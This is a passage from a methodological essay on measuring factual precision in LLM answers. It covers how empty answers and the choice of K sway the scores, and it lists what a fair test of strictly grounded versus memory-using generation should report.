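The scoring of empty answers matters most for strict grounding, which produces more refusals. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1% when responses without claims scored zero, and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues excluded them. A strictly grounded system that often declines could therefore score very low or very high depending on how empty answers are counted.

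The choice of K has a similar effect. The untrained model's biographies scored 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. A low K also hides the value of extra claims. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) and *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead check for particular facts that an answer should contain, and *Beyond Precision* gives more weight to the important ones. These checks are closer to what a reader cares about than a count of claims. But if the list of expected facts comes from the retrieved passages, they can't measure what the model adds from memory.

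### What a convincing test should report

Amatya and colleagues recommend a common evaluation that reports relevance, claim counts and refusals, with code that matches the paper. A comparison between strict grounding and answers that use memory needs a little more. At a minimum, it should report:

1. Results for the same model and questions with memory only, passages only, and both. The prompts should differ only in which sources they allow, with the same answer format, length limit and permission to decline.
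2. Separate results for passages that are complete, incomplete, irrelevant and false, divided by whether the model knew the answer beforehand.
3. The average number of true and false claims per answer, as well as precision, before and after the removal of irrelevant and repeated claims.
4. The share of questions the model declined, and precision with and without those questions.
5. A check against a source broader than the collection that supplied the passages, with people reviewing a sample of rejected claims from each version.
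6. The uncertainty in each difference, and whether the ranking changes with another judge or another K.

As with intent-guided decoding, the overall gain or loss depends on how often each kind of passage appears in real searches, so the results for each kind also need to be weighted by that frequency.
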